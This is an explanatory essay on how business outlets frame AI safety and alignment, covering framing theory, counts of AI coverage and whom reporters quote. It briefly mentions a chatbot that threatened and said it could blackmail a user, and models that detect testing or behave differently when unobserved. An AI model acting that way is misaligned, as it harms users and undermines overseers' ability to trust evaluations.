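# How the business press frames AI safety and alignment, and what that does to public understanding

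## What AI safety reporting is, and how a claim about its influence can be tested

AI safety is work to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, misuse or loss of human control. Alignment is the part of this work in which researchers try to make a system pursue what its developers or users intend. Journalists at business outlets such as the Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times and Bloomberg cover this work, along with the products and finances of the companies that build the systems. It is much harder to determine how their coverage affects what readers believe than to determine how they describe the work.

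### What "safety" means

An example of safety work is a company paying chemists to try to get a nerve agent recipe out of a chatbot before its release, then training the model to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a real alignment failure. An early version of a leading chatbot occasionally produced threats, and one user reported a message that began "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you". The system was misaligned because neither the developer nor the user intended this behavior.

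It is less clear than the example suggests whose intentions count. They may be those of developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole, and these groups want different things. Some safety engineers therefore object to treating alignment as a kind of safety. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that intentions are subjective, so a system can meet them and still do harm. For example, an assistant that helps its user commit a burglary is aligned with that user but harms the victim.

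In news stories, "safety" covers at least three problems that call for different work. The first is protecting users from a harmful product, such as a chatbot that agrees with a suicidal person's worst thoughts. The second is misuse of a capable tool by a criminal or terrorist. The third is loss of control, where a system acts outside human direction and people cannot correct it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev wrote with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sets separate priorities for each. For vulnerable users, it recommends gradual release and real-world trials, much as in medicine. Its recommendations against biological misuse include having suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA. For loss of control, it calls for tests that still work when a model can detect that it is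 being tested.

Specialists do not agree on the boundaries either. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) restricts safety to unintended harm and leaves deliberate attacks to security. An international expert report, as summarised by the sustainable-development institute IISD, puts loss of control in the same category as ordinary malfunction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people could lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it, although many writers tie loss of control to misalignment.

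Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) give the widest definition in *What Is AI Safety?*, counting any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They think many researchers would accept that definition but not follow it, because people in the field often use the term to mean catastrophic risks from future systems and treat bias or privacy as a separate subject. So a reporter can accurately quote two "safety experts" in one article who are talking about different things. The terms also change between the research and the headline.

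### The business press and its readers

The business press consists of the news outlets and desks that report mainly for investors, managers and professionals. Besides the three already named, it includes The Economist, Fortune, Forbes, CNBC, Business Insider, and the business desks of Reuters and the New York Times.

Readers of the business press control a lot of money. *Financial Times tops financial readership poll* (Griffith, 2009) reported that the Financial Times and its website reached 45% of respondents in a survey of about 10,000 senior financial decision-makers. InPublishing's *FT best for reaching Europe's business elite* gives a lower figure for a broader group, a little over 23% of 444,000 senior European executives. That figure comes from the first edition of an Ipsos MORI survey to include phones and tablets. Both figures are old and cover only one newspaper, so they are better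 evidence of who the audience was than of how large it is now.

Stories from these outlets also affect people who never read them, partly because investors act on the coverage. In *Giving Content to Investor Sentiment*, Tetlock measured the daily pessimism of a popular Wall Street Journal column and found that high pessimism predicted falling share prices, followed by a recovery. The recovery suggests that the pessimistic columns didn't contain new facts about what companies were worth. If they had, prices would probably have stayed down.

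Other newsrooms also use the material, most directly when they subscribe to a wire service such as Reuters. McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, a study of the 1968 US presidential campaign, found that different outlets largely agreed on the major stories and suggested that the wire services were a large part of the reason. Officials are also part of the intended audience, but the readership surveys did not count them, and how much a minister's view of AI depends on the Financial Times is unknown.

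### Frames and agendas

A frame is the angle a writer gives a story by selecting some aspects of it and omitting others. What the writer omits may matter as much as what they include. In the standard account, Entman's *Framing* (1993), a frame can define a problem and suggest a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy, though it need not do all four.

A framing effect occurs when the angle of a message changes a reader's opinion. Entman's example is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. Given a choice between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% of subjects took the certain option. Other subjects were given the same choice described in terms of deaths, with either 400 people dying for certain or a two-in-three chance that all 600 die, and only 22% took the certain option.

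Only the wording differed between those two versions, but two news articles about the same event usually differ in their facts as well. Readers who react differently to them may therefore be responding to the information rather than the framing. Entman also cautions that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences anyone, because readers bring their own ideas to what they read.

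An invented case shows how much the choice of angle can leave out. Ellen Marsh works at a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models. Her team checks whether a new model behaves the same way when it appears to be unobserved. She resigns, and writes to colleagues that managers have cut the checks on the next model from ten weeks to three. The company answers that automated tools now do the same work faster. It plans to list its shares in the spring. A markets reporter might write:

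> Shares in the lab's largest backer fell 2% on Tuesday after the lab's head of model testing quit, months before a planned listing. Analysts called the dip a buying opportunity and still expect the new model to launch on time.

A reporter who covers people and careers might write:

> Ellen Marsh, one of the lab's first employees, has quit after months of friction with its technology chief. She is the third senior researcher to leave in a year, and rivals have already contacted her.

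And a reporter who covers risks to the public:

> A leading AI company cut safety checks on its most powerful model by more than two-thirds, according to the scientist who ran them. Outside experts want regulators to delay the launch until someone independent repeats the tests.

Every sentence in all three stories could be true. The market story presents the problem as a threat to a valuation and omits both what Marsh's team tested and her complaint. The personnel story attributes the problem to a clash of personalities, which makes it easy to forget the factual question of whether three weeks are enough. The public-risk story includes the complaint and a remedy, but it omits the automated tools, which might be a perfectly good answer to the complaint, and the listing, which might be a reason for haste. Because it describes the work only as "safety checks", its readers may well picture a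 chatbot that harms children rather than a model that behaves differently when it isn't being observed.

Adding the company's denial as a last paragraph would do little to change this. Entman distinguishes scattering opposing facts through a story from giving readers a second interpretation they are as likely to notice as the first.

Agenda-setting is a different kind of influence, in which the amount of coverage affects which issues people think are important. In autumn 1968, McCombs and Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the key issues were, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also coded the campaign coverage in nine newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts that people there used. The correlation between the emphasis on each issue in major news items and the voters' judgements of its importance was 0.967, out of a maximum of 1.

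That number is weaker evidence than it looks. The tables list only five main issues, and a high correlation is easier to get with so few. The study also compared voters as a group with the media as a group, without matching each voter to what they had read. And importance is different from opinion, since somebody could rank AI among the top issues of the day and still think the fears about it are overblown.

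### Four links

The claim that business reporting has made people afraid of AI, or complacent about it, involves four steps: what researchers and companies say, what journalists print, what readers take in, and what readers then believe or support. Each step needs its own kind of evidence.

| Link | Evidence that tests it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers and companies say | Comparison of papers and company statements with the articles about them; studies of whom reporters quote and who pays | Whether anyone read the articles |
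| What journalists print | Content analysis: systematic coding and counting of features in a defined sample of articles | What readers noticed |
| What readers take in | Survey experiments, in which researchers show randomly chosen groups different texts and compare their answers; questions about facts | Whether people would have opened the article, and how long they remember it |
| What readers believe or support | Repeated opinion surveys; survey experiments with questions about attitudes and policy | In surveys, what caused a change; in experiments, whether it lasts |

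People can learn a fact from the news without changing their attitudes. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with Focus Online, a large German news site. Participants browsed what looked like the normal homepage, where researchers had placed either a true story or a false one. Among readers given a true story that crime had fallen, 68.5% afterwards answered correctly that it had, compared with 35.2% of those given a false story that it had risen. Yet the two groups felt about equally safe walking alone after dark and supported facial recognition in public places to about the same degree. Stories on unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap also had large effects on knowledge and roughly none on attitudes or policy preferences.

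Most of the gap in knowledge remained when the researchers ran the crime stories as sponsored content from a site they had made up. The gap was 23.7 percentage points, compared with 33.3 for the newsroom's version.

None of this was about AI, and Focus Online is a general news site. Participants also saw one short item and answered questions immediately afterwards. Months of repeated coverage might change attitudes that a single item does not, particularly on AI, where people's views are less settled than on crime. Still, evidence that readers absorbed a frightening fact about AI does not show that they want a different policy.

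### Why worry that follows coverage proves little

Suppose that coverage of AI risk doubles in one month, and a poll the month after finds more people worried. The articles may not have caused the worry, because both increases may share a cause, such as a powerful new model, a serious accident or a warning from a chief executive. Reporters write about the event, but people also hear about it from colleagues, watch a video or try the model themselves.

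Readers can also influence coverage. News outlets are businesses, as Anand and colleagues stress, and look for content that interests readers, so worried readers may get more worrying articles. King (2019), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, adds a third difficulty, spillover, in which one story may reach everybody, including the people a researcher hoped to use for comparison.

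McCombs and Shaw knew these objections and conceded that their correlations did not prove an effect. They answered the objection that voters and journalists were simply responding to the same events by arguing that hardly anyone sees a presidential campaign except through the media. That reply is fair for 1968 but much weaker for AI, because many readers use AI at work.

Nieman Lab describes research that sorted Wall Street Journal articles into 180 topics and used them to predict the stock market. On average, the predictions amounted to about a quarter of actual returns. Bybee, one of the researchers, explained that this depends on journalists finding the information that matters. Economic events move prices and also get reported, so the topics could predict returns even if the Journal's coverage had no effect on the market.

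To get around this problem, researchers look for coverage that varies for reasons unrelated to events. *Journalists and the Stock Market* (Dougal, Engelberg and colleagues, 2012) uses the rotation of Wall Street Journal columnists, whose turns to write did not depend on what the market was doing. Some columnists were habitually more optimistic than others. Adding the columnist's identity to a standard statistical model of daily returns on the Dow Jones index increased the share of variation the model explained by about 35%. That increase is relative to a share that is normally small, since daily returns are close to unpredictable. Still, the study provides rare causal evidence from a business newspaper, although it concerns prices rather than beliefs.

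Choosing publication dates at random gives a better test still. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, recruited 48 mostly small American outlets and had groups of them publish articles on agreed subjects. They picked the dates at random, so outside events were no more likely to fall in the weeks with the articles than in the weeks without them. Discussion of the broad policy area on Twitter rose by about 62.7% of a normal day's volume, or 13,166 extra posts over the week. The experiment again concerned general news, and it measured how much people posted, which can increase without anyone changing their mind.

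A business editor could try the same with AI safety by commissioning features that aren't time-sensitive, publishing each in a randomly chosen week, and comparing what readers think in weeks with and without one. Breaking news can't be scheduled at random, so researchers studying a sudden surge of coverage have to rely on weaker comparisons.

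## Counts of coverage: which stories about AI get told, and how often safety is one of them

Researchers have published dozens of counts of AI news, most of which sort articles by tone or type of risk. Very few cover business outlets separately, and none from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how often those outlets write about alignment. The share of business coverage that concerns AI safety is therefore unknown, though the existing counts give a rough idea of it. They also show how much the figure depends on choices researchers make before reading any articles.

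### How a content analysis works

A content analysis requires choosing a sample of articles, writing a codebook (the rules for sorting them) and checking that different people who apply the rules get the same answers. Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026) show each step in *Covering AI in Danish business*, which looks at how Danish media covered AI in Danish companies during 2025. All three trained as journalists, and Vestergaard works for the business daily Børsen.

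A search of a media archive for articles that had "AI" or "artificial intelligence" near the top, a word such as "company" or "firm", and a Danish location returned 1,203 results. Of the 1,189 that were not behind a paywall, a manual check found that only 498 were really about AI in a Danish company. Another 83 were duplicates and 608 were about something else, so relying on the search alone would have more than doubled the count.

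They coded each article for the tone of its headline and subheading and for one main topic. The first version of their codebook had five grades of tone and nine topics. When all three independently coded the same ten articles, they agreed unanimously on tone only 25% of the time and on topic 50% of the time, largely because they couldn't say where "weakly positive" stopped and "strongly positive" began. They cut the grades to three and the topics to six, and agreement improved. However, they tested the new version on the same ten articles, which they had already discussed, so the improvement is weak evidence that they would agree more on new articles.

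Even when coders agree on which headlines are negative, the count doesn't measure worry about AI, still less worry about safety. One of the codebook's examples of negative tone is a trade magazine's headline, "Missed robot gains are costly in the construction industry", which looks like a complaint that builders use too little automation. The researchers also coded as negative 78% of the 27 articles about companies that use little or no AI, or about 21 of the study's 107 negative articles. In some of those articles, the bad news is that firms are falling behind.

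Three people can read a thousand articles, but for samples too large to read, researchers search for keywords or have a language model label the articles. A keyword search applies the same rule every time but misses any article that describes the subject in other words. A language model can identify the subject without the keyword, but its mistakes are harder to predict, so researchers have to check its labels against human labels on a smaller sample.

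### Four frames, 2012 to 2020

The best count for comparing business outlets with general ones covers 2012 to 2020 and is now mostly of historical interest. For *Contending Frames* (2021), Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched 7.9 million English-language articles in a database of American news sources and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They used keywords to look for four frames: a race between countries or companies ("AI Competition"), the wealth AI will create ("Economic Gold Rush"), the jobs it will replace ("World Without Work"), and weapons that select and attack targets without human supervision ("Killer Robots").

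Only 3,207 articles, or 2.6%, used any of the four stories. Competition was the most common, with 1,702 uses, followed by World Without Work with 688, Economic Gold Rush with 670 and Killer Robots with 480. Most of the other articles were things like financial reports, product advertisements, or articles that mentioned AI only in passing.

The 2.6% is low partly because so much of the sample isn't journalism. Three press-release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, supplied about 43% of the articles that mentioned AI. PR Newswire supplied 28%, or roughly 35,000 articles, and used a frame in about 2% of them. The rate was around 6% for Forbes and 8% for the New York Times. These rates are approximate because they are calculated from each outlet's share of the articles, which Imbrie and colleagues gave as a rounded percentage.

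Outlets differed much more in which frames they used than in how often they used them. The table shows each frame's share of an outlet's total frame uses, calculated from the published counts. Seeking Alpha is a website for investors, and Morningstar is an investment research company.

| Outlet | Frame uses | Competition | Economic Gold Rush | World Without Work | Killer Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
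| Forbes | 450 | 51% | 21% | 18% | 10% |
| Seeking Alpha | 221 | 14% | 36% | 48% | under 1% |
| Morningstar | 199 | 56% | 33% | 9% | 2% |
| TheStreet.com | 171 | 64% | 22% | 8% | 7% |
| Investor's Business Daily | 65 | 63% | 18% | 15% | 3% |
| The New York Times | 312 | 34% | 2% | 25% | 39% |
| CNN | 249 | 48% | 7% | 23% | 22% |

Forbes used frames 450 times, including Economic Gold Rush 96 times (21%) and Killer Robots 43 times (10%). The Times used frames 312 times, including Economic Gold Rush 7 times (2%) and Killer Robots 121 times (39%). Killer Robots made up 6% of frame uses across the five business outlets and 31% across the Times and CNN. The Times figures cover the whole newspaper, including its business desk.

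The business outlets did write about harm from AI, but mostly about harm to employment. Almost half of Seeking Alpha's uses were World Without Work, a higher share than at either general outlet.

Killer Robots is the study's closest category to safety, but the match is loose. Its search terms included "existential risk", "threat to humanity" and "human control", but also "slaughterbots", "laws of war" and the number of a Defense Department directive. An article about human extinction therefore counted the same as one about arms negotiations in Geneva. The frame's share of AI articles peaked in 2015, when the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was seeking a lot of publicity, which suggests that much of this coverage was about weapons. In 2020 the frame appeared 96 times, in 0.2% of AI articles.

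A search of this kind can miss stories like that of Ellen Marsh, the invented head of model testing who resigned over shortened checks. None of the three versions of her story contains "existential risk", "human control" or any other term that Imbrie and colleagues give as an example of the Killer Robots frame. The search would probably have put even the version about public danger, in which safety checks were cut by two-thirds, among the 97% of articles with no frame.

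To check for misses, they read 250 of the articles and found six that the search should have caught, which they took as reassuring. At that rate (2.4%), the search would have missed about 2,900 of the roughly 122,000 articles in which it found no frame, nearly as many as the 3,207 it caught. With only six cases the estimate is very uncertain, and the true number of misses could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,000 to 6,000. Still, the four frames may have been almost twice as common as reported.

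They also counted the people and organisations named in these articles. Politicians and technology executives appeared most often. Elon Musk was the most frequent name in Killer Robots stories, and Donald Trump was the most frequent in stories about competition and jobs. AI companies made up 41% of the organisations mentioned in Economic Gold Rush stories, and universities 3.5%. Even in Killer Robots stories, AI companies made up 32%, universities 10% and non-governmental organisations under 5%. Academics were not prominent in these stories, although the figures cover mentions rather than quotations, which other researchers have studied separately.

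The database had no articles from the Wall Street Journal. Imbrie and colleagues warn that adding or removing outlets would change their results, and this is a serious concern because Seeking Alpha and the Times differ so much.

### Risks in the news, 2022 to 2024

Newer studies use lists of risks instead of frames, which should show more directly how often coverage is about safety. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers English-language articles published online between January 2022 and October 2024, a period mostly after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to pick out articles that described an effect of AI, summarise each harmful effect in a sentence, and assign the sentence to a category. This left 16,312 articles from 27 countries that reported at least one harmful effect.

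About half of those articles (50.6%) covered societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation, and 32.9% covered legal risks and threats to rights. Cognitive risks, which include over-reliance on AI, appeared in 14.2%, and content safety risks, such as sexual deepfakes, in 8.3%. Existential risk ranked fifth of the six categories at 7.24%, ahead of environmental risk at 1.9%.

The rank is less reliable than it sounds, because Allaham and colleagues dropped six of their twelve original categories that GPT-4o was bad at recognising. One of the six, system and operational risks, covers malfunctions and the misuse of AI in critical settings, so it includes a good deal of what engineers would call safety. It accounted for 14% of all the harmful effects the model found. When all twelve categories are ranked by number of effects, existential risk comes ninth, with 3.5%, though the counts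 for the dropped categories are the least trustworthy.

Existential risk appeared in 7.24% of the articles that report harm, or about 1,180 articles. That is a little under 3% of the 42,853 articles on AI that the researchers collected.

They tested GPT-4o on 1,060 summaries that two of them had coded by hand. The two coders agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.97, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The coders had marked 38 summaries as existential risk. GPT-4o found 95% of those, but a quarter of the summaries it put in the category didn't belong there, so it would have reported about 48 cases instead of 38. If it made errors at the same rate in the full sample, the true share is somewhat lower than 7.24%.

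The model's instructions, as reprinted in the paper, define "existential threats" as risks to do with unequal access to AI, fairness and accountability, which is almost word for word the definition of a different category. This may be a mistake in the printed version. If the model did receive that text, it must have relied on the category's name rather than its definition, since it correctly identified nearly all the real cases.

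The second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers fewer countries in more detail. It analysed 12,385 articles from the US, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It used the same database, period and method of finding harmful effects as the first, so agreement between the two studies is not independent confirmation. This time the researchers used seven categories from an AI risk repository compiled at MIT, including one for "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That category appeared in 20% of the American articles, level with discrimination and behind socioeconomic and environmental harm (37%) and malicious use (31%).

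The 20% figure is much higher than the 7% mainly because its category is much wider. It includes misalignment, where AI pursues goals that conflict with human ones, and dangerous capabilities, but also unreliable systems, systems whose decisions no one can explain, and the question of whether AI systems deserve rights. Allaham and colleagues don't report these separately, so a chatbot that gets its sums wrong counts the same as a model that deceives its developers.

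Other parts of the safety debate fall outside the category. Regulatory failures and the release of unsafe systems by companies racing each other both count as socioeconomic and environmental harms. A coder could reasonably put Marsh's complaint there, next to articles about the electricity use of data centres.

#### Left, right and business

Both studies used ratings from Media Bias Fact Check, a website that places news outlets on a scale from left to right. Across all 27 countries, existential risk appeared in 9.1% of right-leaning outlets' articles on harm and 6.8% of left-leaning outlets'. Figures for single regions can depend on very few articles. In Australia and New Zealand, the right-leaning share was 23.1%, which could be just three articles out of thirteen.

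The American outlets differed more in what they meant by a risk than in how often they mentioned it. In stories about system safety, left-leaning outlets tended to report on weak or unreliable systems, such as ChatGPT's crude and easily broken guardrails, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control. Discrimination appeared in 36% of right-leaning articles and 25% of left-leaning ones. Right-leaning outlets often used it to mean bias against conservatives, or an image generator that portrayed America's founders as people of colour, whereas left-leaning outlets often meant things like mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour. The percentages alone could therefore lead readers to think that the right worries more about the same problem.

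The "left" and "right" groups are mostly political and general outlets, such as Vox, Slate and Mashable on the left and Hot Air, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller on the right. Forbes, Fortune, Business Insider and CNBC together supplied about 30% of the American articles in the six-country study, but the ratings split these business outlets between two middle groups, with Business Insider and CNBC in "left-center" and Forbes and Fortune in "right-center".

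The "right-center" group happens to be a fairly good sample of business journalism, since more than nine in ten of its articles came from Forbes, Fortune and Fox Business. Among its articles that reported some harm, socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 40.2%, the highest share of any group. The share was only slightly lower in the "left-center" group, at 37.7%, but fell to 25.7% in right-leaning outlets. The right-center figure fits the older figures for Seeking Alpha, where jobs were the dominant worry.

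The sample is weakest on subscription newspapers. The software used in the six-country study retrieved only 17.5% of the articles sought, and paywalls were one of the main reasons. The Economist contributed 26 articles, and the Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times and Bloomberg are not among the outlets that supplied most of the sample. The evidence on business coverage in these studies therefore comes mostly from free outlets, which may well have different readers and reporting habits from subscription ones.

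### What exists for business outlets in 2025 and 2026

Among recent counts, the Danish project comes closest to measuring business coverage. Of its 498 articles, 47% were positive, 32% neutral and 21% negative. A third of the articles were about strategy and positioning, meaning a company's plans, investments or place in the market, and 19% were about how the technology works. Safety was not one of the project's six topics. The closest was "regulation and frameworks", which covers legislation, responsibility and data security. It accounted for 6% of articles in trade media and 18% in national news media.

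Those figures can't show how often the stories are about safety, and the missing category is only one reason. Vestergaard and colleagues excluded any article without a clear connection to a Danish company, so a report on a failed safety test at OpenAI would normally be excluded, even if it ran on Børsen's front page. They also grouped Børsen with the general national newspapers.

*The Many Morals of AI* (2026), the newest large dataset, is broader, covering 12,924 articles from 12 news sources. It labels each story's moral, its keywords, whether it is positive or negative, and the industry it concerns. The subtitle refers to a "cautionary bias" in North American coverage, so the stories there apparently lean towards warnings. The industry label describes a story's subject, not its publisher. Because the dataset is public, someone could search its keywords for alignment or loss of control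 without collecting new articles, but 12 sources would leave few business outlets to compare.

Commercial firms such as CARMA also monitor coverage, but mainly to see how companies come across. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that there is still relatively little large-scale research on how people discuss AI. The business press has probably been neglected because its most important titles charge for access and because researchers who count mentions of risk are usually interested in the public as a whole.

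### Do journalists hype AI?

The counts also disagree on whether journalists exaggerate what AI can do. Rasmus Nielsen, writing as director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, thinks they often help to exaggerate it. He relies mainly on a review of 30 published studies, written by Saba Rebecca Brause and co-authors. Most of these studies found coverage growing rapidly, with "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Nielsen adds a British count from 2018, in which nearly 60% of articles were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement, and Canadian research that found AI covered more as business news than as science. CAIS's *Factsheet 7 Media Coverage*, from a German centre for internet research, also reports that earlier studies found coverage mostly positive and focused on benefits.

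João Magalhães and Rik Smit dispute the charge. They examined coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. According to *Less hype, more drama*, the University of Manchester's summary of their study, they found plenty of fascination with ChatGPT but also tension and uncertainty about where the technology was heading. Writers in all three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. The coverage shared an assumption that AI will transform society whatever anyone does, even if nobody knows how.

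Magalhães doesn't think this excuses the journalists. He argues that they served the interests of the big technology companies by treating AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more space to people who want to resist the technology. He and Nielsen both believe that coverage helps the industry, but they disagree about whether it does so by being enthusiastic.

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies cover different periods. Nielsen acknowledges that the older studies generally predate the boom in coverage of generative AI, while Magalhães and Smit's period includes the first ten months after ChatGPT. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares articles from before and after the launch, using software that identifies situations such as danger or deception from the words that typically describe them. Coverage became more focused on risk, or more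 alarmist, and vague, unexplained references to "AI risks" became more common. The direction of this change is plausible, although the measure is crude, since only about 48% of the passages that the software marked as risky situations mentioned AI as part of the situation.

Timing doesn't explain everything, however. In Denmark in 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, positive headlines about AI still outnumbered negative ones by more than two to one.

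The researchers also measure different things. For example, CAIS lists Fast and Horvitz's study of 30 years of New York Times coverage among those that found a generally optimistic tone, while *Method, Mind, and Morality* cites it for finding growing concern about losing control of AI. Both descriptions can be right, because fears about control can grow while most articles are still optimistic about other topics, such as medicine.

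Hype can also be negative. Nielsen counts wild claims about future existential risks as sensationalist coverage, and he complains more broadly that reporters accept claims about what AI can do, or might one day do, at face value. If an article repeated a chief executive's warning about superintelligence without checking it, the article would count as negative in a study of tone and as hype by Nielsen's standard. *AI Hype in Journalism* (2026), the introduction to a special issue of the journal Digital Journalism, goes further and treats hype as a system of practices rooted in the norms of journalism and digital media. On that view, counting positive headlines hardly tests for hype.

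The risk studies provide a little evidence on tone, although they weren't designed to measure it. In the 27-country sample, about half the articles that described any effect of AI described at least one harmful effect, and in the six-country sample the share was 59%. Many of those articles presumably described benefits too. These shares make it unlikely that coverage is uniformly positive, but they don't show that the press is fixated on catastrophe. Allaham and colleagues see little sign that news media have adopted a doomsday narrative.

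For the business press, the choice of outlet is probably the most important explanation. The Danish figures provide the cleanest comparison, because the same people applied the same rules to articles from the same year. In trade media, 54% of articles were positive and 11% negative, compared with 38% and 34% in national news media. A study's findings on tone would therefore depend heavily on which of the two it sampled. Vestergaard and colleagues ran no statistical tests, but a difference of that size is unlikely to be an artefact of the coding.

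A Dutch study that directly compared business newspapers with national ones also supports this. According to Allaham and colleagues, Vergeer (2020) found that the business newspapers were generally more favourable to AI. Magalhães and Smit studied three general newspapers, so their finding of tension and doubt could be correct without applying to the Financial Times. The Dutch study predates ChatGPT, and no one seems to have repeated the comparison since safety became a regular subject for business reporters.

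## Who is quoted, who pays, and what readers click on

One possible reason the business press covers AI more favourably is that its reporters quote different people. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) looked for a connection between sources and tone in 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, published between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students coded whether each article gave more weight to AI's benefits or its drawbacks, and whether the people it cited were invested in the AI product under discussion. University researchers counted as invested if they were working on the product.

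| Articles | Number | Mainly benefits | Neither dominates | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citing only invested people | 52 | 71% | 8% | 21% |
| Citing invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 22% | 32% |
| Citing no invested people | 41 | 12% | 17% | 71% |
| Wall Street Journal | 100 | 58% | 15% | 27% |
| New York Times | 60 | 38% | 18% | 43% |
| Washington Post | 48 | 29% | 21% | 50% |

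The subject of a story can determine both whom the reporter quotes and the tone, so these figures don't show that the quotations set the tone. A reporter writing about a new voice assistant calls the company, while one writing about a man arrested because of a faulty face match calls his lawyer. The first article would probably be cheerful and the second grim even if neither reporter quoted anyone.

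Among articles that cited only invested people, 38% of those in the New York Times emphasised costs, compared with 7% in the Wall Street Journal. There were only 52 such articles across all three newspapers, so each percentage comes from a handful of cases. Vicsek and colleagues read the critical articles closely and found that the journalists had added their own objections. So a reporter who talks only to the developer can still write a critical article, but the Journal's reporters rarely did. The Journal was no more prone to hype than the other two newspapers, and some of its articles mainly criticised hype.

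These findings may not apply to coverage of safety. The articles all predate ChatGPT, only a few mentioned a threat to humanity, and words such as "superintelligence" almost never appeared. The pattern might even reverse for safety stories, because the heads of AI companies are among the people who warn of catastrophe. An article that quoted only Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on the risk of extinction would count as citing only invested people, but it would be gloomy. OpenAI would still gain something, because readers would get only its account of the danger.

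### How much companies dominate

The best-known count of sources is a fairly old British factsheet, Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018). It examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream UK news outlets. A third of the sources came from industry, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. There were six times as many industry sources as government ones and nearly twice as many as university ones, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. One article in eight mentioned Elon Musk.

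The share was much higher in the New York Times. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a sample of the paper's AI articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. Only 6% came from civil society organisations, according to the full report, *Selective Perspectives*. Barakat also noticed that articles called people from companies "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert", as if the real experts worked at the companies. The report quotes Abeba Birhane, an AI researcher at the Mozilla Foundation, who says that reporters "just end up becoming a PR machine themselves for those tools".

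The 67% figure supports that complaint less than it seems to. An article about a product launch or a lawsuit against X would naturally quote people from the companies, even if it was critical of them. The claims about labels depend on examples that Barakat selected. She also thinks the findings are probably typical of mainstream news, but that doesn't seem to be true everywhere.

German newspapers and magazines quoted scientists about as often as companies on language models. Lüders, Promies and colleagues (2026), in *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?*, studied ten publications from November 2022 to April 2024. They used software to find people's names in 905 articles, then hand-coded 1,247 appearances by people quoted on language models. Companies and other for-profit organisations accounted for 30.1% of these appearances and science for 29.8%. Musk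 and Altman appeared 33 and 32 times, but 83% of the people quoted appeared only once.

About 4% of the appearances were by scientists whose research was tied to organisations such as Google DeepMind. If they all count as industry, that raises the companies' share to 34.4% and lowers independent science's to 25.5%. Lüders and colleagues also sorted the experts by what they knew. About 41% had practical experience of building or using the technology, mostly at AI or software firms, and only 20% contributed scientific knowledge of how it works. Readers of articles about safety depend heavily on that scientific knowledge to learn whether a company's test was any good.

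Part of the gap between the German and American figures is probably due to method. Barakat counted everyone quoted, while Lüders and colleagues counted only people who said something about language models. Germany also has no company as prominent as OpenAI whose staff reporters would naturally call. None of the ten German titles was a business newspaper, and Barakat studied the New York Times as a whole, so neither study shows whom business reporters quote.

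*Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026), a content analysis published in Journalism & Mass Communication Quarterly, examines whom the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal quoted and whom they held responsible for creating and solving ethical problems with generative AI. The newspapers attributed responsibility to society more often than to individuals. Research of this kind usually counts both companies and governments as part of society, so a reader could learn that society should solve a problem without learning whether the developer or a regulator should act.

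Academics are not always an independent check on companies either. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted mentions in 114 major news outlets, up to September 2019, of the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. The 16% with ties to industry received 64.8% of the mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations. More than half of the academics had no mentions.

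Companies like to hire people who are already famous, so industry ties don't necessarily bring publicity. Either way, a reader who saw a professor quoted on AI in those years was often hearing from someone with industry ties.

### Why companies are the usual source on their own safety

For many journalists, companies are the easiest people to reach. In interviews for the same Reuters Institute study, one British technology reporter estimated getting at least one email a day that mentioned AI. Some reporters said they regularly wrote stories from press releases, and some admitted to reusing quotations from other outlets' articles. Someone quoted in one story is therefore likely to be quoted in several more. Universities have press offices too, but many can't match the efforts of a large technology company.

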